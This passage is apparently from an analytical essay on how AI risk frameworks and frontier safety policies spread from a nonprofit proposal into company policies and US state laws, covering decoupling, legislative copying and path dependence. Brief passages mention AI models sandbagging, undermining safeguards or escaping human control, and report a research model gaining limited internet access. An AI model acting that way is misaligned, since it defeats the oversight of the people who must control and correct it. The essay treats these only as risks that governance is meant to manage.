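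Sometimes a general rule does not suit an organisation's work. The organisation would lose support if it ignored the rule, and it would also damage its legitimacy if it admitted that its official structure doesn't match what it does. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually keep the structure and loosen its connection with daily work. They make their goals vague, inspect little and trust people to act in good faith. A hospital, for example, promises to treat patients but avoids collecting figures on how many it cures. This need not be fraud, since staff may be working hard to get good results by informal means. But it allows organisations in the same industry to have similar official structures while working in very different ways.

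Decoupling makes imitation easier. If a company can adopt a rival's principles without changing its products, it has little reason to check whether those principles suit it. Decoupling also means that a count of the risks in published frameworks can overstate how many risks anyone is managing.

Interviews with corporate ethics staff offer some evidence that this happens in AI companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews held between February and July 2023 with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. The staff had often set up procedures, such as required documentation and reviews before a product's release, but had much more difficulty changing the products, over which they had no authority. One recalled that the ethics team "had no actual responsibility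 for any product" and had to find product teams willing to work with it.

Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees made more progress on an ethical problem when they could present it as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", because concerns that fit neither description tend to drop out. Harms that had not yet happened were especially hard to explain to product teams. If that is typical, companies may neglect speculative risks even when their published principles cover them.

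The study gives a one-sided view of the companies because the researchers did not interview the product managers who turned the ethics teams down. The researchers found interviewees partly through personal networks and earlier interviewees' recommendations, so the sample may not be typical of the industry. The decoupling was also incomplete, since some interviewees did get products changed.

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

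The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest (83), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (both 67). IBM scored 53, eight other companies scored between 37 and 50, and Apple came last with 13. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's guidance may have helped them, but they are also large developers that publish a lot about their models, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, in July 2023.

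Results also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged only 17 per cent on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no images or audio received the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection provided enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. This fits what the ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues about lacking authority.

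Sixteen companies made the same commitments and scored from 13 to 83 per cent, which looks very much like the pattern that Meyer and Rowan described. However, the scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but keeps the details secret gets a zero. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. The wording was also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. There are no scores from before July 2023, so the results cannot show whether signing changed what any company did. They show that the public could not verify about half of what the companies had promised, but not that the companies broke their promises.

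### What would count against the theory

Critics complain that institutional theory can explain anything. *Speaking for Human Being* (2024), an essay that responds to these critics, lists among their main charges that the theory is circular and treats everything as institutional. The newsroom study illustrates the problem. Becker and colleagues attribute the similarities between guidelines to imitation under uncertainty and to professional ties, and also describe AI itself as a coercive force. That claim stretches the theory, which originally defined coercion as pressure from other organisations and from society. If a technology can count as coercive, it is hard to think of any set of similar guidelines that the three pressures could not explain. Becker and colleagues attribute the differences between guidelines to national and organisational peculiarities.

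Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that the same mechanisms can also drive organisations apart. He points out that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that convergence was more important than divergence. Powell has since asked what happens when the pressures conflict, for example when two professions disagree. This adds to the difficulty, because if the same pressure can make organisations either more alike or more different, neither result tests the theory.

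Researchers could test these explanations by committing to predictions before they read the documents. If imitation matters, organisations that read one another's policies or exchange staff should have more similar policies than organisations that face the same problem without any contact. Mimetic pressure, the pull to copy others when unsure what to do, should weaken as people come to understand a technology, so newsrooms with years of AI experience should borrow less than beginners. A law should change the clauses it regulates, mainly in companies it covers. If companies elsewhere made the same changes at the same time, something else was probably responsible. Decoupling, in which companies adopt policies but don't follow them, should be most common where outsiders cannot check results.

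Social media were also new and uncertain for journalists and worked in much the same way across countries, so the theory predicts similar guidelines. Yet earlier researchers cited by Becker and colleagues found "no homogeneity" in newsrooms' social media rules. Those studies were small and may have looked for closer agreement than a 60 per cent threshold requires, but they suggest that uncertainty alone does not make policies converge.

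### What copying saves

Imitation can also be sensible. DiMaggio and Powell recognised that an organisation facing an unclear problem may find a workable solution at little expense by borrowing one. They added that similar organisations find it easier to deal with one another and to attract staff, though similarity does not make them better at their work. A small newspaper with no lawyer or AI specialist would probably get a better policy by adapting the BBC's than by writing its own.

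Shared rules are also easier to use. A freelance photographer who sells to three newspapers benefits if all three have the same rule on AI-edited pictures, and readers can learn one label instead of three. Wang and colleagues likewise see an advantage in voluntary commitments because they can align companies' practices across countries with different legal systems.

The efficiency argument is strongest when the borrower has reason to think that the original works. Organisations that borrow AI guidelines often lack such a reason. Only four of the 52 newsroom guidelines mention any means of enforcement, so a newsroom that wanted to learn from a competitor's experience would have had little evidence beyond the competitor's reputation.

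Frameworks can also be compatible without being copied in full. Newspapers that want to use the same label for AI images need a common definition, but they can list different risks. None of the 52 guidelines mentioned the exploitation of workers who help to train AI systems, though any newsroom could have added a rule on it without making its policy less compatible with the others.

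## How the frontier safety template spread from companies into law

Frontier safety frameworks are easier to trace than newsroom guidelines, because some companies named their sources and legislators publish their drafts. Between 2023 and 2026 the same structure spread from a nonprofit's proposal to company policies, and then to the laws of three American states. The evidence of copying is strongest at the beginning and end of that chain and weaker in the middle, where companies and European officials wrote similar documents in their own words. The state laws leave out the original proposal's condition for when a company must stop.

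### A nonprofit's proposal and the first policies

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies adopt responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable until those protections improve. Anthropic had released the first such policy a week earlier, with METR's help. It credited METR's framework as its inspiration and thanked the organisation for "substantial advice and collaboration" on the commitments.

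METR was consulting several parties about such policies, so other developers may have heard the same advice. It expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough and described its proposal as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for a similar approach and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

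A policy of this kind has five parts. The company starts with a threat model, a plausible way a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold for that threat. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such a weapon. Evaluations test how close a model is to the threshold, for example by measuring how much the model helps novices. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards, mainly measures to stop customers from misusing the model and tighter security for its weights. Finally, if the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or halts development.

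OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both have this structure under different names. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has "High" thresholds, which require safeguards before release, and "Critical" thresholds, which require them even during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The only evidence of borrowing here is that the frameworks are similar. That could be because the companies imitated Anthropic, took advice from METR or faced similar problems.

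Some later policies also share wording. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely match Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft's critical level for weapons covers a model that helps an expert to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat", and OpenAI's uses the same phrase. This is probably not a coincidence, because the two companies have been partners since 2019, but the match alone does not show which of them wrote the phrase first.

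### The Seoul promise and twelve policies

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A few companies had already chosen to do this on their own, and at the summit their competitors publicly promised to do the same. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three, and its December 2025 edition covers twelve.

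The promise probably accounts for much of that growth, but not every company that signed it published a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, names six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a policy.

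METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
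| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The elements found in every policy are also the least distinctive, since almost any company with a risk policy would promise safeguards, accountability and updates. Capability thresholds and conditions for halting are more specific to METR's proposal, so their presence in eight or nine policies is better evidence that the template spread than the full agreement on safeguards.

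METR's counts record whether a framework includes an element, but not how strong that element is. For instance, METR counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's final framework of August 2025 dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities.

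Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies had evidently not copied one another's strongest commitments, even though these were public. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. They also cover only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices could still score badly. Stelling and colleagues disclose a potential conflict of interest, which is that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

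### Which dangers the companies chose

METR also lists the threats that each policy covers. Eleven of the twelve policies, all but Cohere's, cover biological or chemical weapons. Ten cover cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's malware category counts. Only six cover automated AI research, in which a model speeds up the development of its successors. Those six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

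Even these counts may overstate coverage. Anthropic is counted among the ten companies that cover cyberattacks because version 2.2 of its framework discusses them, but the company had not decided what level of ability should trigger safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four risk areas, and that most do not explain why they left others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for documenting their reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish tests for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible, severe and new, but do not explain why the risks they excluded fail those tests. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find kinds of risk nobody had yet listed.

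Companies may have left risks out without explanation because they copied a list, or because they studied the alternatives and never published their reasons, and outsiders can't tell which. Wherever a company's first list came from, the company has no stated method for finding risks that the list missed.

Several policies depart from the common list. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere is also one of the few companies to explain an exclusion. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with self-replicating AI, because it considers the studies of them methodologically immature and often lacking a clear threat model. Cohere did not simply adopt a competitor's list, though its judgement is debatable because waiting for mature studies could mean waiting until the danger is close.

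NVIDIA's framework covers manipulation and unlawful discrimination on a large scale as well as the usual weapons and cyber risks. Google DeepMind has thresholds for harmful manipulation and misalignment, which most of its competitors lack. It is also the only company to cover all four areas that Stelling and colleagues suggest a framework should include (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control). OpenAI breaks down the risk of AI autonomy further than others, with separate entries for self-replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests).

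The companies' frameworks share a core, and some add to it. The core could come from copying or from similarities between the companies' models. The additions are harder to explain by copying, and they show that at least some companies made their own choices.

### The European code and California's statute

Stelling and colleagues identify two jurisdictions that had written company frameworks into regulation by the time of their assessment: the European Union and California.

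The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The measure closest to the companies' policies, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each serious risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly placed its models at level 2 and defined level 3 before they reached it. The code's drafters almost certainly knew of the companies' policies, but the code resembles those policies in structure rather than wording.

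The drafters also made changes. They required the tiers to be measurable, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The code also lets a tier take account of a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities.

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, borrows explicitly from the companies' frameworks, which its findings describe as an existing industry practice. The findings also credit a state working group on frontier models with sound principles for AI policy. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Legislators had first tried a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025),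 a law firm's briefing, recounts that they passed it in 2024 and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer must address, and these correspond to most of the elements in METR's comparison. The statute adds duties that a voluntary policy could not impose on competitors. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

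One of the ten topics is how a developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the statute does not require the developer to name any result that would prevent deployment. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, adds that neither state's law explicitly requires any particular test.

If a company includes a stopping condition in its framework, California can fine it for not following that condition. This makes a voluntary promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will pause" takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by writing "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used such discretionary language for important actions, and that it was still unclear what would count as a violation.

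### New York replaces its own bill

Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was the first to follow, even though its legislators had already passed a different bill.

That bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required each large developer to write a "safety and security protocol" and implement appropriate safeguards. It banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect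 on 1 January 2027.

The amendments replaced almost the whole text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and much of the new version follows California's law nearly word for word. It has the same definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, and the same ten topics in the same order. California requires developers to describe how they approach each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. Gluck thinks the different verb may make no practical difference, though "handles" could suggest that New York expects more evidence of implementation.

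Even the findings in the two states' laws match, including the description of company frameworks as "an industry best practice". California calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York applies the same three adjectives to "disclosures". New York also replaced its own definition of AI, which referred to "human-defined objectives", with California's. The wording of California's definition probably began with the OECD.

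| Provision | California | New York, first version | New York, amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
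| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of ownership | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The most important provision New York dropped was the ban on deployment, which came closer than anything else in these state laws to the stopping condition in METR's proposal. New York also dropped the general duty to implement safeguards and a requirement to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Cooley also lists an annual audit and whistleblower protection as dropped, but neither is in the version of the bill that the amendments repealed.

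The amended law also narrowed reporting by adopting California's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the first version, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under California's definition, unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the theft would not be reportable until somebody was hurt, unless another part of the definition applied.

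New York also added a requirement that large developers register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their owners and help pay for the office. The department can write further rules, whereas California's technology department may only recommend changes to definitions. New York kept its 72-hour deadline but did not adopt California's whistleblower protections, and it exempted universities engaged in research.

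One reason to copy another state's law is to make compliance easier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the earlier differences had raised concerns about a patchwork of rules for companies operating nationally. Identical definitions reduce that problem, but easier compliance does not explain why New York gave up the ban and the higher fines, since a company could have complied with both states' laws by meeting the stricter one. Hochul's amendments brought New York's law closer to California's in strength as well as vocabulary.

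### Illinois and the federal draft

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modelled substantially on the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ten topics and the definition of catastrophic risk. It combines New York's deadline for reporting incidents and ownership disclosure rules with California's whistleblower protection.

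The Illinois law's main new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit addresses a weakness of the template, which began with companies writing their own rules and reporting on their own compliance. But the auditor checks only whether a framework covers the ten topics and whether the company follows the law's requirements, so a framework with a short list of risks could pass.

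Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. If so, the laws' shared template now affects people in the other 47 states, whose legislators never voted on it.

A separate bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have linked Illinois to the European Union's safety requirements instead of copying California's. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met those conditions by agreeing to follow the EU requirements.

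U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's draft *FRONTIER Act*, dated 22 July 2026, would bring the template into federal law. It copies California's definition of a frontier AI framework word for word and reuses most of the topics that a framework must cover. The draft omits California's separate item on applying mitigations, yet later items still mention "such mitigation". The phrase seems more likely to be left over from California's list, though it could refer to "risk mitigation" in the first item.

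The federal draft's audit clause closely resembles the one in Illinois's law. Both require an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", and both forbid financial interests between auditor and developer. The federal draft appeared about two weeks after Illinois enacted its law. The federal drafters may have copied Illinois, or both may have used an older text.

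The federal drafters changed other parts of the template:

- The theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, which closes the gap that New York copied.
- A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include some companies that spend heavily but earn too little to meet the states' revenue threshold of $500 million.
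- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks.
- Organisations with a federal licence would assess the very largest developers.

Unlike the Illinois auditors, the licensed organisations would judge whether a framework is adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state laws leave that judgement mostly to the developer. The test would be difficult to apply because assessors would have to compare benefits such as better medicine with risks such as an engineered pandemic on one scale. It would at least let an outsider object that a company had prepared for the wrong dangers.

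Legislators also adopted only some of the threats in the companies' policies. Six of the twelve policies cover automated AI research, but the state laws' list of harmful conduct covers only weapons, escape from human control, and crimes and cyberattacks that an AI commits without human supervision. The July federal draft has nearly the same list. The later draft that Hashim and colleagues describe brings automated AI research back by adding a category for recursive self-improvement.

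### Common thresholds and the changes of 2026

The frameworks share a structure, but their thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a Critical threshold, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

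Anthropic had no cyber threshold by then. Version 2.2 of its policy had left open whether to set one, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities but has not committed to strengthening its safeguards in response to any result. The company that published the first framework had therefore made it optional to address one of the most common risks in METR's comparison.

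Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that companies could exceed, with a shared way of measuring it. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each route to harm, this is

*expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success*.

The method calculates expected harm with and without AI and adds up the differences across all routes. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts of one type each year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises by $25 million to $45 million. The method also adjusts for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher if the developer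 publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

A single unit of harm would let a regulator compare companies that now use incompatible definitions, but the numbers are not yet ready for that use. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model to an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other values as illustrative. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they propose testing whether a model makes AI progress noticeably faster than its previous trend, rather than estimating harm.

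They also worry that if one company adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors will come under pressure to match it. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released. Each company could then relax its standards by pointing to the others, and the frameworks would become more alike as they became weaker. A common minimum would limit this, but the proposal covers only cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. A regulator who adopted only this proposal would set no minimum for manipulation or any other risk.

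The laws have begun to affect the company policies that inspired them. Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, the month before California's statute took effect. They scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because they judged it more comprehensive. If other companies do the same as Anthropic, the documents that regulators can enforce may be less comprehensive than the companies' voluntary policies.

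The condition for stopping has also weakened in the company policies it came from. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) covers a statement by critics who objected that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic has described safety as a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several developers. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, because a careful company that stops may lose its place to a less careful one. It also supports a legal rule that binds every developer, which none of the three states has adopted.

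In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Under a threshold policy, a company adds safeguards when a test reveals danger. A safety case requires the company to argue for safety before it proceeds, which may help with dangers its tests were not designed to find.

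The next common rules may come from the White House. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These steps implement a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. Until then, the obvious documents for an auditor to check a company against are the company's own frameworks.

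## Why early risk categories persist

The first people to list the risks of AI could choose any categories they liked, but later authors have had to work with categories that colleagues, auditors and legislators already use. Path dependence, in which early choices make later departures from them difficult or unlikely, could explain why authors writing about AI agents in 2026 still use headings that others devised for older and simpler systems.

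The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout of the 1870s survived because typists had learned it and employers bought machines that typists could use. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that the evidence for a faster rival layout was poor. If they are right, typists lost little by keeping QWERTY. An old risk category may also survive because it is useful, so its age does not show that it is flawed.

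### Four reasons to keep an existing list

W. Brian Arthur, an economist who studied competition between technologies in the 1980s, identified four conditions that make an early choice more attractive the longer people stay with it: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. All four have counterparts in AI frameworks.

A company that tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons has already hired biologists and designed experiments. Running the same tests on its next model costs much less than starting a new programme on another risk, such as manipulation. Users of a risk classification also do set-up work. The MIT AI Risk Repository mentions organisations that have built a set of controls, a governance toolkit and an incident tracker on its categories. If the MIT team rearranged the categories, these organisations would have to redo some of that work.

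Auditors' experience also helps early risk categories persist. An auditor who has checked twenty frameworks for privacy recognises a weak privacy clause quickly, but may not know what to ask about collusion between trading agents. The client therefore gets a better audit of the familiar risk, which is a reason to keep that risk at the centre of the framework.

Early risk categories persist partly because a category becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Once a law refers to a list of topics, companies save effort by using the same headings, and regulators can compare the results. Researchers also benefit from stable categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository team used a language model to rate the governance documents in the AGORA collection against the repository's subdomains, and anyone repeating the exercise later needs the subdomains to stay the same.

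Finally, authors cover the risks they expect readers to look for. A reviewer will probably notice if a framework has no section on privacy, but few would notice if it had no section on the welfare of AI systems.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that early choices are even harder to reverse in politics than in markets. Customers can abandon a bad product, but voters often cannot tell which policy caused a problem. Politicians may leave office before a slow reform shows results, and legislators often deliberately make rules hard to change. Much of this applies to AI frameworks, especially now that some are law.

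However, a keyboard can have only one layout at a time, while a drafter can add collusion to a list of risks without removing privacy. Path dependence therefore helps explain why old categories survive, but it is a weaker explanation for why new ones are missing. Old categories crowd out new ones only where they compete for something scarce, such as money for testing or a committee's time. A company that can afford only four testing teams has to close one before it can start on a fifth risk, but an academic compiling a list can add a fifth without dropping any.

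### The Pólya urn

In the Pólya urn, a model from probability theory, early luck can determine the long-run result. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Suppose each ball is a mention of a risk in a published framework, with red for biological weapons and blue for collusion between AI agents. Each new author picks an earlier mention at random and copies it.

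The chance that the first ball is red is 1/2. If it is, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3, and after that the chance of a third is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is

*1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4*.

Three blues in a row are just as likely, so in half of all runs the first three draws are the same colour. A big early lead is therefore common, even though neither colour has any advantage.

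After three reds, the urn contains four red balls and one blue, and the chance that the next ball is red is 4/5. As the draws continue, the share of red settles down to some fixed value. Starting from four reds and one blue, that value has the same probabilities as the largest of four numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. The largest number is below one half only if all four are, which has a probability of (1/2)^4. The chance that red holds a majority in the long run is therefore

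*1 − (1/2)^4 = 15/16*,

or about 94 per cent.

Later draws have less and less influence. If the fourth draw is blue, red's share falls from 80 per cent to 67. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 80 of them red, a blue draw lowers red's share only to 79.2 per cent. An author who wanted to change which risks people write about would have had far more effect with one of the first frameworks than with the hundredth.

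The model assumes that authors copy risks at random, in proportion to past mentions, but real authors consider whether a risk is serious. Most also list several risks at once, so a mention of weapons need not replace a mention of collusion. The model leaves out new risks, as well as outside events such as the release of ChatGPT, which can prompt dozens of authors to write about the same thing.

In another respect, the model probably understates persistence. It gives every mention equal weight, but authors are more likely to copy a famous document than an obscure one. If a colour's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share of the balls, eventually only one colour is drawn, whereas in the basic urn the minority colour keeps being drawn.

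The urn example shows that one AI risk can appear in four times as many frameworks as another without being more important. Whether this has happened in a particular case depends on how the authors chose their categories, which the MIT team documented in unusual detail.

### How the MIT team adapted two older classifications

Slattery and colleagues built two classifications for the AI Risk Repository, one for the causes of risks and one for the kinds of harm. They started each from an existing taxonomy because this was faster than sorting hundreds of risks from scratch. They acknowledged that an existing framework acts as a "lens" that may distort what other authors meant, and tried to limit this by sorting each risk by its author's exact words.

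The MIT coders based their classification of causes on a 2016 taxonomy by computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He described eight pathways to dangerous AI. The danger can arise on purpose, by mistake, from the environment or from the system itself, in each case before or after deployment. The coders kept the division by timing but found "cause" too vague, so they asked instead whether a human or an AI caused the risk and whether the outcome was intended.

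They chose Yampolskiy's taxonomy partly because it was popular, ranking fifth by citations in their set. By March 2025 it had fallen to seventeenth among a larger set of documents, but they still used its division by timing. They had also chosen it for being simple, comprehensive and clearly defined, so they had no strong reason to start again. Even so, the structure outlasted one of the reasons for adopting it, as we would expect under path dependence.

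A 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind was a starting point for classifying kinds of harm. It was among the most cited taxonomies, and its categories were among the most comprehensive.

| Weidinger's areas of risk (2022) | MIT domains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security |
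| Misinformation harms | Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |
| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

Six of the seven MIT domains match Weidinger's areas, in the same order. The seventh is new, and in March 2025 it contained 26 per cent of the risks in the database, more than any other domain. The MIT team had therefore taken most of its structure from a taxonomy that lacked the largest category, but it noticed the omission and fixed it. It was able to because other authors had already written about these risks.

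The categories soon stopped changing much. One researcher sorted 100 risks, which led to the new domain and several new subdomains, and then sorted another 100. Sorting the remaining 577 led to only one structural change, which separated AI systems with dangerous capabilities from those that pursue their own goals. This could mean that the categories already fitted the risks well, or that a researcher with a nearly complete set of categories tends to fit every risk into one of them.

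Two examples suggest that the categories did hide some risks. The second draft had a separate subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, but the third did not. These weapons now share a subdomain with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so readers can't tell from a count by subdomain how many documents discuss them. The repository also includes a 2023 framework by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker about the harm AI does to animals. The MIT classification has no subdomain for animals, and Slattery and colleagues recorded the whole framework under environmental harm.

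A related project started from a different list and did include harm to animals. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 documents and sorted large-scale risks into 13 categories, guided by the definition and examples in the EU's AI Act. One category is harm to non-humans, which covers animals and AI systems capable of suffering. Others are warfare and irreversible social change, neither of which has its own heading in the MIT classification. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both projects, so a disagreement between two schools of thought is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of it comes from scope, because Uuk's team looked only at risks to whole societies or economies, and the starting list probably explains some of the rest.

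Uuk's taxonomy also shows how a list can return to the institution it came from. The AI Act's examples of systemic risk draw on what "international approaches have so far identified". Uuk and colleagues used those examples to choose their search terms and organise their results, and they hoped the taxonomy would inform official guidance on the Act. An official who consulted it would find academic support for many of the Act's examples, but the researchers had found those papers partly by using search terms based on the same examples.

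### The twenty-fourth subdomain

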